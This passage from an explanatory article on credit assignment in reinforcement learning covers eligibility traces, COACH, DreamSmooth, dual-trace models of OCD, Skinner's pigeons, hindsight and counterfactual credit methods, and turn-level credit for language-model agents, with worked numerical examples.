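Their algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback in place of the TD error and multiplies it by a trace of past policy gradients. This spreads credit without rewriting any rewards. On a robot that acted every 33 milliseconds, COACH first shifted the feedback back by six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, to allow for reaction time. It then used a λ of 0.95 for ordinary feedback of +1 or −1, which gives a half-life of about 0.45 seconds. For a special reward of +4, λ was 0.9999, so the trace would keep about 70 per cent of its strength after two minutes.

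The trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave the +4 reward. The reward reinforced everything the robot had done on the way, and the robot then went to the cylinder without the ball. COACH learned this and four other behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned three of the five. Mild praise sometimes made TAMER unlearn an action, because it could lower TAMER's estimate for an action that had earned stronger praise before. The only trainer was one of the researchers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how other people would fare.

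MacGlashan and colleagues prove that COACH converges to a locally best policy if the feedback equals each action's value or advantage, but their proof covers only the basic update, without the trace. If the trainer gave the exact advantage at every step, a trace would add only noise, because the advantages of later actions average zero whatever the agent did before. If the trainer gave the action's value instead, later values would not average zero, and the trace could credit an action for approval of the next one. The same could happen if the trainer pressed the button only occasionally, and mostly to approve.

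*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapts COACH to neural networks by storing short stretches of experience and averaging their traces. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) removes λ, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, and restores the γᵗ factor that Nota and Thomas found missing from most policy gradient methods. This version converges whether the trainer gives rewards, marks actions as right or wrong, or gives advantages. The paper contrasts this result with the original COACH.

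### Smoothing rewards to make them easier to predict

Some agents learn a model of their environment, including its rewards, and practise inside it. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) found that such models often fail to predict rare rewards at all. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 at a moment that is hard to identify from a camera image. Predicting the reward one step too early gives a squared error of 1 on each of two steps, while always predicting zero gives that error on only one step, so training favours ignoring the reward.

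DreamSmooth spreads each reward over neighbouring steps before storing it, so that predicting a reward slightly too early or too late is penalised less. The agent trains only on the smoothed rewards. Lee and colleagues tried a bell-shaped spread, an even spread over nine steps and an exponential spread that only moves rewards later. On two robot manipulation tasks and a simulated digger, the bell-shaped and even spreads greatly improved the results of DreamerV3, a leading model-based agent. Smoothing made little difference on standard benchmarks where rewards were already easy to predict.

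On Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, those two spreads made the agent worse, even though its model detected rewards more reliably for 15 of the 19 achievements it reached. Lee and colleagues suspected that the model was predicting rewards before the agent had earned them. They compared spreads that moved rewards only later, only earlier and both ways. Moving them only later worked best and only earlier worked worst, which supports their explanation.

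They offer two proofs that smoothing preserves the best policy, one using potential-based shaping and the other using equal totals. Neither proof accounts for the end of the episode. The exponential version, as they implement it with a decay of 0.3, gives a reward on the last step a weight of only 0.7, because the rest would arrive after the episode is over. This is a milder form of the forward-spreading error. The even spread instead gives the last reward too much weight. It fills in the missing steps after the end by repeating that reward, which therefore counts 5/9 + 4/9 + 3/9 + 2/9 + 1/9 = 1.67 times. A final reward of 0.7 would then beat a reward of 1 in the middle of an episode.

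These errors probably mattered little in the robot tasks, where episodes ran for hundreds or thousands of steps and did not end when the agent earned a reward. They would matter for a robot whose episode ends when it makes a delivery, unless the designer adjusted the reward at the last step to restore the original total.

Later tests suggest that smoothing helps only in some tasks. *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (2025) found that smoothing helped in most environments but hurt in the most complex one, where the learned reward model was still inaccurate and smoothing led the agent to expect rewards for wrong actions. *SLOPE* (2026) added smoothing to another model-based agent in tasks that reward only success, where an agent that almost never succeeds has almost no rewards to spread, and found no significant gain.

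## Using different decay for good and bad outcomes

In every method so far, the trace fades at the same rate whether the later error is positive or negative. An agent can instead keep two traces that fade at different rates, so that a positive error reinforces actions far back in time and a negative error affects only the latest few. Such an agent can learn to favour an action that loses on average, even if it keeps a separate estimate for every state and learns from data generated by its own policy. A single decay rate is harmless under those conditions.

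### One trace for each sign

The agent keeps two traces, z₊ and z₋, each with an entry for every state or action. The fractions of z₊ and z₋ that survive each step are ν₊ and ν₋, which replace the γλ of TD(λ). The agent changes every estimate by αδz₊ if the TD error δ is positive, or by αδz₋ if δ is negative. The rest of the algorithm is the same as TD(λ).

Suppose an agent takes an action and, L steps later, either gains R with probability p or loses S. All estimates start at zero, so the only non-zero error is the outcome itself. By then the action's traces have faded to ν₊ᴸ and ν₋ᴸ, and the average first update is:

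α × [pRν₊ᴸ − (1 − p)Sν₋ᴸ]

Suppose an agent gains 1 or loses 2 with equal probability, 10 steps after an action, so the action loses 0.5 on average. With ν₊ = 0.95 and ν₋ = 0.8, 60 per cent of the positive trace is left when the outcome arrives, but only 11 per cent of the negative trace. The bracket is then 0.5 × 0.599 − 0.5 × 2 × 0.107, or +0.19, so the agent raises its estimate of the action even though it loses on average.

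The update is positive whenever:

(1 − p)S / (pR) < (ν₊/ν₋)ᴸ

The left side is the ratio of the expected loss to the expected gain, which is 2 here. The right side grows exponentially with the delay, passing 2 at five steps and reaching 5.6 at ten. With a ten-step delay, the agent could therefore lose 5.5 half the time and the first update would still be positive.

*Pathological Reinforcement in Sign-Gated Dual-Trace Temporal-Difference Learning*, a preprint posted in August 2025, derives this condition and calls the result "undesirable reinforcement" when the expected reward is zero or negative. It uses a slightly different timing convention, in which an event enters the trace one step later than in TD(λ) and a reward labelled L steps after the event is included in the error one step earlier. The exponent is therefore L − 2, which changes the example's update from 0.19 to 0.16.

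The preprint also proves that the average update does not depend on γ. This holds because the preprint sets the two decay rates directly. If a designer instead set them to γλ₊ and γλ₋, lowering γ would shrink both traces but leave their ratio, and so the threshold, unchanged.

### When the estimates are no longer zero

With a single decay rate, a critic eventually compensates for the credit the trace loses to decay. We can test whether it can also do this when good and bad outcomes have different decay rates by giving the critic a separate estimate for each step between the action and the outcome, and setting γ to 1.

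The state just before the outcome has a trace of 1 for either sign, so its estimate settles at the correct value, −0.5. From then on, the final error is +1.5 or −1.5 with equal probability. Those errors average zero, and with a single decay rate they would leave every earlier estimate unchanged on average. With two rates, the state one step earlier receives 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.95 from the good outcomes and loses 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.8 from the bad ones, a net push of +0.11. Its estimate rises until its own TD error cancels that push, which happens at −0.39. The state before it settles higher again, and so on back to the action. The total excess after L steps, when ν₊ is the larger rate, is:

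m × (ν₊ − ν₋) × (1 − ν₊ᴸ)/(1 − ν₊)

Here m is the average contribution of positive final errors, 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.

| Steps from action to outcome | Average first update, divided by α | Estimate the agent settles on | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.39 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.002 | −0.08 | −0.50 |
| 5 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.50 |
| 10 | +0.19 | +0.40 | −0.50 |
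| 20 | +0.17 | +0.94 | −0.50 |
| 30 | +0.11 | +1.27 | −0.50 |

So the critic makes the distortion worse. At delays of 22 steps or more, the agent values the action above 1, even though the action's best possible outcome is worth only 1. More episodes do not help, because learning stops at these values.

The excess comes from randomness that the critic cannot predict. If the action always lost 0.5, every error would shrink to zero and the estimate would settle at −0.5 with any pair of decay rates. If the outcome became visible one step after the action, the estimate would settle at −0.39, however long the loss itself took to arrive.

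An inflated estimate matters only if it changes a ranking. If two actions have equally uncertain outcomes at the same delay, their estimates are inflated by the same amount, and the agent still picks the better one. But an agent choosing between this gamble and a certain reward of 0 would gamble. With a delay of ten steps, it would also prefer a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 2 to gaining 1 for certain, because it would value the gamble at 1.03. Reversing the decay rates makes the agent too cautious. It would value an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 1 at −0.40, although the gamble is worth +0.5.

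The preprint's main theorem does not cover this build-up, because its setting contains a single event with no features at any other time. Every later state has a value of zero whatever the agent learns, which leaves nothing to bootstrap from. With TD(λ)'s timing, the estimate for the event would settle at +0.19. With the preprint's timing, the event has not yet entered the trace when the error that would correct its estimate occurs, so each repetition adds the same amount on average and the estimate grows without limit. This growth would also occur with equal decay rates, so it comes from the order of the calculations. The preprint extends its result to small features at other times, with a conservative lower bound on the average update. It establishes the direction of an update but does not show which policy an agent ends up with.

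### A model of obsession and compulsion

The idea that unequal traces might produce harmful behaviour came from psychiatry. In *Cell Reports* in 2022, Yuki Sakai, Yutaka Sakai and colleagues proposed it as an explanation of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have intrusive thoughts, such as whether they locked the door, and feel driven to repeat actions such as checking it. Their simulated agent moves between a relief state and an obsession state. Sato, Shimomura and Morita (2023), in *Opponent learning with different representations in the cortico-basal ganglia pathways*, reused the environment and gave its numbers:

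| State | Action | Cost | Chance of moving to the other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | React to an intrusive thought | 0 | 100% |
| Relief | Do something else | 0 | 0% |
| Obsession | Perform the compulsion | 0.01 | 50% |
| Obsession | Do something else | 0 | 10% |

Each time the agent remains in the obsession state, it loses another 1 unit of reward. Nothing in this world earns a positive reward, so the best policy is never to react to the thought. Once the agent is in the obsession state, though, performing the compulsion is sensible, because it carries only a small penalty and is the quickest way out.

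Using two traces can upset this. Suppose the critic has the correct values for an agent that normally ignores the thoughts and always performs the compulsion when obsessed. With γ = 0.5, as in both papers, the relief state is worth 0 and the obsession state −0.68. Reacting to a thought produces an immediate error of 0.5 × −0.68, or −0.34. Each compulsion then produces an error of +0.67 if it works and −0.67 if it fails. With equal decay rates, these later errors cancel on average, leaving the reaction with an average credit of −0.34. With ν₊ = 0.9 and ν₋ = 0, the reaction gets credit for the relief but no blame for the failures. Over all the attempts it may take to escape, this adds 0.55, for a total of +0.21. The agent learns to react to the thought because reacting comes shortly before relief.

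The cycle developed in the team's simulations when ν₋ was much smaller than ν₊, according to *Studying the OCD cycle*, a summary from the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, where some of the researchers worked.

### The evidence from patients

The team then had 45 patients with OCD and 168 healthy people play a game for money. On each trial, the player chose between two stimuli. Some stimuli won or lost money immediately, and others did so three trials later, which made it harder to connect the result with the choice. Sato and colleagues report that patients learned about the immediate stimuli as well as the healthy players did, but learned less about the delayed ones.

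The researchers fitted each player's choices with a model that had a learning rate, a measure of how random the choices were, and separate decay rates for positive errors (ν₊) and negative errors (ν₋). For patients, the best-fitting ν₋ was much smaller than ν₊. Some healthy players showed a similar, milder imbalance. Among patients who took serotonin enhancers, the standard drugs for OCD, the imbalance was closer to normal, and Univ Journal, a university news site, reports that it disappeared as the dose increased. Patients on high and low doses may differ in other ways, so the relationship with dose alone doesn't show that the drug reduced the imbalance. NAIST suggests that patients with a large imbalance may not respond to behavioural therapy alone, and that measuring the imbalance before treatment might identify them.

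Earlier work had linked serotonin to the memory of actions that end badly. In *Serotonin Affects Association of Aversive Outcomes to Past Actions*, Tanaka, Shishida and colleagues (2009) raised or lowered volunteers' supply of tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin. People with low tryptophan learned more slowly when punishment came late, and in a fitted model, the trace for aversive choices was longer in people with more tryptophan in their blood. Tanaka was also the corresponding author of the 2022 paper. A meta-analysis, *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*, finds a small-to-moderate association between serotonin and learning from punishment (a standardised difference of 0.32, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 0.59) and none with learning from reward. But that measure covers learning from punishment in general,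 so it doesn't distinguish a weaker response to every punishment from a shorter memory for what preceded it.

Brain cells seem to have separate traces for strengthening and weakening a connection. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, a review, describes experiments on slices of cortex in which a chemical signal arrived after the activity that had made a synapse eligible for change. Strengthening the synapse required norepinephrine, and weakening it required serotonin. *Norepinephrine potentiates and serotonin depresses visual cortical responses by transforming eligibility traces* (Hong, Mesik and colleagues, 2022) calls the traces "silent" because they have no lasting effect until one of these signals converts them. This makes two decay rates biologically plausible, but it is very indirect evidence about the choices of a patient in a money game.

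Behavioural studies of OCD disagree even on the simpler question of whether patients learn worse from bad outcomes. *Altered Reward Processing in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* cites two earlier studies that found a greater impairment for negative feedback, and two others that used a different kind of task and found no impairment.

### A similar cycle from two learning systems

Sato and colleagues produced the cycle in an agent without explicit eligibility traces. Their agent averages the values from two systems. The first uses a successor representation, which describes each action by how often the agent can expect to take every action afterwards, giving less weight to later ones. When an error changes the value of performing the compulsion, this system also changes the value of reacting to the thought, because that reaction usually leads to the compulsion. It therefore spreads credit much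 as a long trace does. The second system stores a separate value for each action and updates only the value of the latest action.

The first system had a learning rate of 0.09 for positive errors and 0.01 for negative ones, and the second had the reverse. Over 5,000 steps, the agent with both systems often fell into the cycle. Agents with only one of the systems, or with equal learning rates in both, learned to avoid the obsession state.

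Their explanation of why the cycle lasts also covers what happens after values move away from zero. In the relief state, the cycle leaves positive values for both reacting to an intrusive thought and doing something else, with the higher value on doing something else. Suppose the agent then ignores its intrusive thoughts for a while, as it should. Nothing good or bad happens, so the value of doing something else falls towards zero, which is correct. The value of reacting stays positive because the agent has not tried it lately and has had little chance to revise it. Reacting now has the higher value, so the agent returns to the cycle.

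The effect depends on the details of the simulation:

- In runs of 50,000 steps, the cycle eventually stopped, after the two systems' internal values had grown very large in opposite directions. It persisted when the researchers made those values decay by 0.1 per cent per step, or gradually stopped updating the successor representation.
- Making the agent ten times more consistent in picking the higher-valued action delayed the cycle. At fifty times, the cycle did not develop on average within 50,000 steps.
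- Offering eight alternatives to reacting, instead of one, almost eliminated the cycle. Eight alternatives in the obsession state alone did not.
- When choices were as random as in the 2022 simulations, even the balanced agents spent about half their time or more in the obsession state.

Sato and colleagues also simulated the money game with their two-system agent and fitted its choices with the 2022 model. The fit usually gave a longer trace for positive errors than for negative ones, although the agent did not have separate decay rates for them. The patients' results could therefore come from unequal traces or from two systems that learn from different errors.

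They tried to separate the two explanations with another task, which measures how much people plan using their knowledge of where each choice leads. Patients with OCD plan less in that task when they play for rewards. In simulations, shortening the trace for negative errors from 0.4 to 0 did not lower an agent's planning score. The two-system agent did score lower than one with only the successor representation, but it also scored low with equal learning rates, so the score alone does not favour unequal rates.

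A harder problem for both models is that their environment contains only costs and punishments, while patients' planning is impaired in the version of the task with rewards but not in the one with punishments. Sato and colleagues suggest that a separate brain circuit for threats might have the opposite imbalance, spreading bad outcomes over many earlier actions and good outcomes over few. In a redesigned environment, an agent with this imbalance also developed bursts of obsession and compulsion. It assigned the punishment for an intrusive thought to the harmless actions before it, which made the harmful ones look better by comparison. When the researchers changed settings such as γ, the bursts largely disappeared or also appeared in other agents, and they acknowledge that the redesign may be ad hoc. Still, the results show that either imbalance can cause problems, depending on the environment.

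### Unequal treatment in working algorithms

No deployed system appears to use different trace decays for positive and negative errors, although developers do not publish every detail of their training. The nearest published algorithm, Split Q-learning, comes from *A Story of Two Streams* (2019). It keeps separate tables of values for positive and negative rewards and adds them together to choose an action. Each table has its own λ, but this λ shrinks the stored value at each update, so it controls how quickly the agent forgets old rewards, not how much credit a new reward gives to earlier steps. The split also follows the sign of the reward instead of the error, so a reward of 1 counts as good even when the agent expected 2 and the error is negative.

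*Unified Models of Human Behavioral Agents in Bandits, Contextual Bandits and RL* (2020) describes agents designed to imitate people. It represents addiction by an unusually long memory for positive rewards, and Parkinson's disease by a greater weight on negative ones.

Methods for training language models often treat right and wrong answers differently, but the difference seldom depends on delay. GRPO-λ limits the penalty for a wrong answer, but it and S-trace both use the same λ for right and wrong answers. Two methods from September 2026 divide credit unequally among an answer's tokens. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) gives more of the credit in good answers to tokens the model was unsure about, and more of the blame in bad answers to tokens it was confident about. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models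 that answer questions about images. It gives more credit in good answers to tokens that depend strongly on the image and the question, and penalises every token in a bad answer equally.

Unequal weights like these can also shift what a model learns, though the first method has some protection against this. The model's uncertainty is the same for every token it could write at a given point, so all the candidates share one weight for success and one for failure. Suppose these are 1.5 and 0.5, and an answer earns +1 or −1. A token that leads to a right answer 60 per cent of the time gets an average credit of 0.7, and one that does so 40 per cent of the time gets 0.3, so the better token still gets more credit. In the second method, the weight depends on the token itself. If two tokens each lead to good answers half the time, but one has a weight of 1.5 and the other 0.5, their average credits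 are +0.25 and −0.25. The update favours the token more closely tied to the image, which is probably what the designers want, even though both tokens earn the same average reward.

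## Crediting actions that merely came before a reward

An eligibility trace also credits actions that had nothing to do with the reward. If the delivery robot switches on a lamp in the corridor and then delivers its parcel, switching on the lamp gets a share of the credit, even though the delivery would have succeeded without it. This misplaced credit cancels out on average, but in any one run it is noise, and it can leave the robot with a lasting habit of switching on the lamp.

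### Why the credit cancels on average

Suppose the robot switches the lamp on with probability p = 0.6, and every trip earns a reward of 10 at the door. With no critic and γλ = 0.9, the lamp decision gets a credit of 9 whether the robot switches the lamp on or leaves it off. The policy gradient multiplies this credit by 1 − p when the lamp is on and by −p when it is off. 60 per cent of trips therefore push the policy towards the lamp by 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, and the other 40 per cent push it away by 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. The average push is 0.6 × 3.6 − 0.4 × 5.4 = 0.

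The result is the same at any λ and with random rewards, as long as the lamp has no effect on what follows. Recency therefore does not bias the update towards irrelevant actions if the data come from the current policy. If the data came from an older policy that used the lamp on 90 per cent of trips, with no correction for the difference, the average push would be 0.9 × 3.6 − 0.1 × 5.4 = +2.7. A critic that wrongly gave lit corridors a higher value could also bias the update.

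### How noise becomes a habit

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions that both earn a reward of 1, and it subtracts no baseline. For simplicity, let each update change the probability p of the first action directly, adding 0.1 × (1 − p) after the first action and subtracting 0.1 × p after the second. The average change is again zero, but every update makes the agent more likely to repeat the action it just took.

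We can measure the drift with p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the agent is undecided and 0 when it always makes the same choice. Each update multiplies its average across agents by 1 − 0.1², or 0.99, so the average is 0.0016 after 500 updates. An average that low means at least 96 per cent of such agents choose one action more than 95 per cent of the time. By symmetry, half of them settle on each action.

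A trace affects which habits form first. An irrelevant action just before the reward becomes a habit much sooner than one further back, because the speed of the drift depends on the square of the update's size. For an action at the reward itself, the average of p(1 − p) halves in 69 updates. For an action ten steps earlier, with a trace that keeps 0.9 of its strength per step, it halves in 570 updates.

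An accurate baseline removes the drift in this example by making the credit 1 − 1 = 0. A baseline of 0.9 would cut each update to a tenth and slow the drift a hundredfold. Even a baseline that starts at 0 and closes a tenth of its gap to the reward each time adapts quickly enough to leave p typically about 0.11 from where it began. But a baseline removes only the predictable part of a reward. If both actions earned 0 or 2 at random, subtracting the average of 1 would halve the variance of the updates, and the designer would have to reduce the rest with smaller steps or larger batches.

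The drift does more harm when one action is better and the agent stops exploring before it finds out. Suppose the first action earns 1, the second earns 2, and the step size is 0.5. If the agent keeps taking the first action, p rises from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.875, and so on. The chance that it takes the first action every time, and so never discovers the better one, is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 × …, or 29 per cent. A baseline learned from the same experience would soon approach 1, which would shrink the updates and keep the agent trying both actions.

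The baseline has to become accurate early. If p has already reached 0.999, the agent tries the alternative about once in a thousand episodes, and a perfect baseline does not make it try more often. An agent that adjusts the parameter θ from the earlier policy gradient example, instead of p itself, never rules out an action completely, so it can drift back, but this takes longer the closer p is to 1.

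### Skinner's pigeons

In the best-known experiment on habits of this kind, *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner kept eight pigeons at 75 per cent of their well-fed weight. A clock gave them food for five seconds at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. When food came every 15 seconds, six birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly on the count. One turned anticlockwise, one thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and one tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body from side to side, and one made brushing movements towards the floor.

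Skinner's explanation involves the same feedback loop as the agent without a baseline. A bird repeats whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery. One bird that had come to hop from side to side hopped more than 10,000 times after the food stopped before the hopping nearly ceased. When the food resumed after a later break, the same bird began walking about the cage instead, as we might expect if the habit had arisen by chance.

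Later experimenters watched more closely and doubted that chance was responsible. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, gave four pigeons free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, and recorded what each bird did in every second between deliveries. Soon after food, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or did other things that varied from bird to bird and rarely coincided with food. Just before food, all four eventually pecked at the wall containing the food hopper.

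The switch to pecking is hard to explain by Skinner's account. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the hopper opening. Food followed this behaviour most often, so on that account it should have grown stronger. Instead it disappeared abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, without having pecked in the earlier ones. Staddon and Simmelhag suggest that predictable food brings out feeding behaviour before the food arrives, though they say this does not explain every case.

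Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, found even more uniformity. They gave four birds food every 15 seconds, as Skinner had, for 20 daily sessions. All four circled away from the hopper after eating, then returned to its wall, where they bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side and bumped the wall with their breasts. The pattern appeared within the first two sessions. If the habits had arisen by chance, the birds should have differed more. None of the four pecked the wall, which also counts against Staddon and Simmelhag's explanation.

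Timberlake and Lucas conclude that the movements are part of the species' normal search for food. When they put the hopper in the middle of the floor of a large chamber, the birds circled it much as pigeons do when foraging on the ground. They also found that rewarding or withholding food for particular movements could change the behaviour within limits. With so few birds, these experiments cannot exclude a small role for chance, but they make Skinner's pigeons poor evidence that misplaced credit alone creates habits in animals.

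### Credit by closeness and credit by cause

There is better evidence that animals sometimes credit whatever was close to a reward. *The NK1 antagonist L-733,060 facilitates sequence learning* reports that rats learning a sequence of actions at first credit the last response before the reward instead of the whole sequence, and models this with a replacing trace.

Credit can also spread to neighbouring choices after brain damage. The review *Understanding psychiatric disorder by capturing ecologically relevant features of learning and decision-making* describes experiments on monkeys with damage to the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. Healthy monkeys linked an outcome most strongly to the stimulus that had caused it. Injured monkeys could still learn, but they linked outcomes to stimuli that were merely close in time, including some from earlier and later trials.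 A trace could explain the credit to earlier trials but not to later ones, because it only credits what came before the outcome.

People seem able to use either kind of credit. In *Information Uncertainty Influences Learning Strategy from Sequentially Delayed Rewards*, Maulhardt (2023) compares the problem to receiving a compliment at dinner. A cook praised for a particular ingredient knows what to repeat, but a cook praised for the whole meal can't tell which part earned the praise. In the experiment, 142 people made a series of choices with delayed rewards and received either more or less informative feedback. Maulhardt fitted their choices with two models, a trace that credits all recent choices and a model that credits only the choices systematically related to the reward. When feedback was less informative, people shifted towards crediting all recent choices. Their starting condition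 also affected their strategy.

When people cannot tell which choice produced which part of a total reward, spreading credit over recent choices is a reasonable fallback, because the misplaced credit averages out over many trials. This may explain why the volunteers in Tanaka and colleagues' study, who saw only the sum of an immediate and a delayed reward, appeared to use an eligibility trace.

Brain imaging offers some clues to how people link an outcome to the choice that caused it. In *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning*, Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues (2024) scanned people whose choices had delayed outcomes, sometimes with other decisions in between. When an outcome arrived, activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus represented the choice that had caused it. If other decisions had intervened, a region near the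 front of the brain appeared to hold the earlier choice as pending. The more clearly it held that choice, the more clearly the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus represented it later. An eligibility trace cannot hold a choice as pending, because it fades at the same rate whatever the agent is waiting for.

### Averaging over the ways to reach a state

One way to reduce the noise is to credit every route that could have led to a reward. In *Expected Eligibility Traces*, van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that picks up a key, opens a door and finds an unexpected reward. An ordinary trace credits picking up that key, but not the spare key that would have worked as well.

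The expected trace method learns the average trace for each state and uses it in place of the trace from the current episode. Suppose the agent reaches the door with the main key 60 per cent of the time and with the spare 40 per cent, and a trace keeps 0.9 of its strength over the step. An ordinary trace gives a weight of 0.9 to whichever key the agent used and 0 to the other. The expected trace always gives 0.54 to the main key and 0.36 to the spare. Over many episodes the totals are the same, but the updates vary less.

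Van Hasselt and colleagues prove this for any kind of trace, provided the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. In their example, an agent crosses a grid at random and receives a reward of 1 at the far corner one time in five. The first reward came in the seventh episode. TD(λ) updated only the path from that episode, while the expected trace also updated paths from the six earlier, unrewarded episodes.

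An expected trace still assigns credit by recency, averaged over many histories, so a lamp that is on during 60 per cent of trips gets 60 per cent of the credit. When the state omits information, averaging can discard the evidence that distinguishes a cause from a coincidence. In the earlier example, where actions L and R both led to observation C, an ordinary trace ranked L first if λ was above 0.6. An expected trace at C credits L and R equally, whichever one the agent took. The estimates then converge to the same values as in one-step TD, and the agent prefers the worse action at every λ.

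Van Hasselt and colleagues allow a mixture in which a number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the ordinary trace to keep. For linear critics, they prove that the mixture generally settles on the same values as TD with a decay of λη. In the example, the agent would prefer L only if λη exceeded 0.6, so a designer who set λ to 0.95 and η to 0.5 would get the wrong ranking.

Another refinement gives some states more credit than others. In *Selective Credit Assignment*, Chelu, Borsa and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Ms. Pac-Man and added heavy noise to half of its observations. Its performance collapsed, but recovered when they reduced the weight of the noisy steps and adjusted λ to match. Adjusting λ matters because, as they also show, arbitrary weights can make value estimates grow without limit, even when the data come from the agent's own policy.

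### Would the reward have come anyway?

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the decay with an estimate of how much an action contributed. It compares the probability that the agent would choose the action with the probability that it had chosen it, given the state it later reached. If the two are equal, the action made no difference.

Suppose the robot uses the lamp on 60 per cent of its trips and, as before, tries the wrong lobby door one time in five, which ends the job without a reward. For now, suppose also that the final state records only whether the robot made the delivery. Dividing the second probability by the first and subtracting 1 gives each action's contribution:

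| Action | Probability when choosing | Probability given a delivery | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Lamp off | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Right door | 0.8 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Wrong door | 0.2 | 0 | −1 |

The lamp now gets no credit on any trip, whereas with a trace its credit is zero only on average. The delay also no longer matters, so the door's contribution would be the same if the reward came a thousand steps later.

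Meulemans, Schug and colleagues point out in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that the method has a weakness, because a state detailed enough to act on usually contains traces of the agent's past. If the lamp is still shining when the robot reaches the customer, the final state reveals that the robot switched it on. The probability of "lamp on" given that state is 1, so its contribution becomes 1/0.6 − 1 = +0.67. The method has measured the lamp's contribution to arriving with the lamp on, though the reward didn't depend on the lamp. They prove that in the extreme case, where every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the method becomes identical to REINFORCE and just as noisy.

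Their own method, COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis), estimates whether the agent would still have got the reward if it had acted differently. It uses the same ratio but bases the second probability on the reward itself, or on the object that provides it. A delivery earns 10 whether the lamp is on or off, so the lamp's contribution returns to 0. Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA on a task in which the agent must pick up a key to later open a door that gives a reward. COCOA still performed well as the distance between the key and the door increased, while hindsight credit assignment and standard methods got worse.

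COCOA's updates are provably unbiased if the contributions are exact, but in practice the agent has to learn them. Suppose its model puts the probability of "lamp on" given a delivery at 0.7 instead of 0.6. The contributions become +0.17 for on and −0.25 for off, and the average update from each delivery pushes θ towards the lamp by 0.24 × 0.42 × 10, or about 1. Learning the contributions can therefore replace a trace's noise, which cancels out, with a bias that continues until the model improves.

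### Crediting the turns of a language agent

A language model agent takes a series of turns, such as searching the web or opening a page, before it answers. GRPO gives every turn the same credit. Several methods from 2026 are designed to estimate what each turn contributed.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the hindsight ratio. After a successful attempt, the researchers show the model the outcome and measure the probability it now assigns to each of its actions. They add this information to the usual GRPO advantage. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, rose from 77.6 per cent under GRPO to 91.4. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it rose from 66.1 to 73.8, and attempts became shorter. The extra scoring took about 8 per cent of the training time. But GiGPO, an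 earlier method that compares actions taken from matching states in different attempts, reached 90.8 and 72.8, and the differences between the two methods are smaller than the variation between training runs.

The method needs the probability of each action before the outcome was known. Tan and colleagues consider this too hard to calculate, so they use the average hindsight score of all the actions in the attempt instead. This can give a routine action more credit than a decisive one. Suppose the average is 0.6. A routine action that the model rates 95 per cent probable with or without the outcome should have a ratio of 1, but it gets 0.95/0.6 = 1.58. An unusual action whose probability rises from 10 to 40 per cent when the model is told that it worked should have a ratio of 4, but it gets 0.67.

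Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, a method unrelated to eligibility traces despite its name, measure progress towards the answer. After each turn, a frozen copy of the original model estimates how probable the correct answer is, given everything the agent has found. They convert this into a gap that shrinks as the answer becomes more probable, and credit each turn with:

credit = log(gap before the turn / gap after the turn)

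A turn that halves the gap earns log 2, or 0.69, and a redundant search earns nothing. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate gaps cancel when the rewards are summed, so an agent cannot earn more by adding useless turns. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, the method scored 35.6 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter model, against 30.0 for GRPO. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it scored 42.6 per cent, against 36.4 for GRPO.

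A search often helps only when the agent opens one of the results, so Tao and colleagues also pass credit back from the next two turns, with a discount of 0.8 per turn. This means an action can again get credit merely for coming shortly before a useful one. If opening a page halves the gap, the page gets a credit of 0.28, and an unrelated search two turns earlier gets 0.18. In single training runs with the smaller model, looking too far ahead cut the score to 28.9, below GRPO's, and giving the turn credits too much weight cut it to 31.1. The frozen model's estimate is also only a proxy for progress. A page that happened to mention the right name might raise the answer's probability without providing evidence for it.

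In October, *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that lets the agent choose which of its turns get extra credit. When its context fills up, the agent writes a summary and cites the turns that mattered. If the attempt succeeds, the cited turns get the extra credit. On BrowseComp-Plus, the method scored 47.0 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 41.4 for the best competing method, and 40.6 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 32.1. The test had only 83 questions, so the larger model's lead is about five questions, averaged over three runs.

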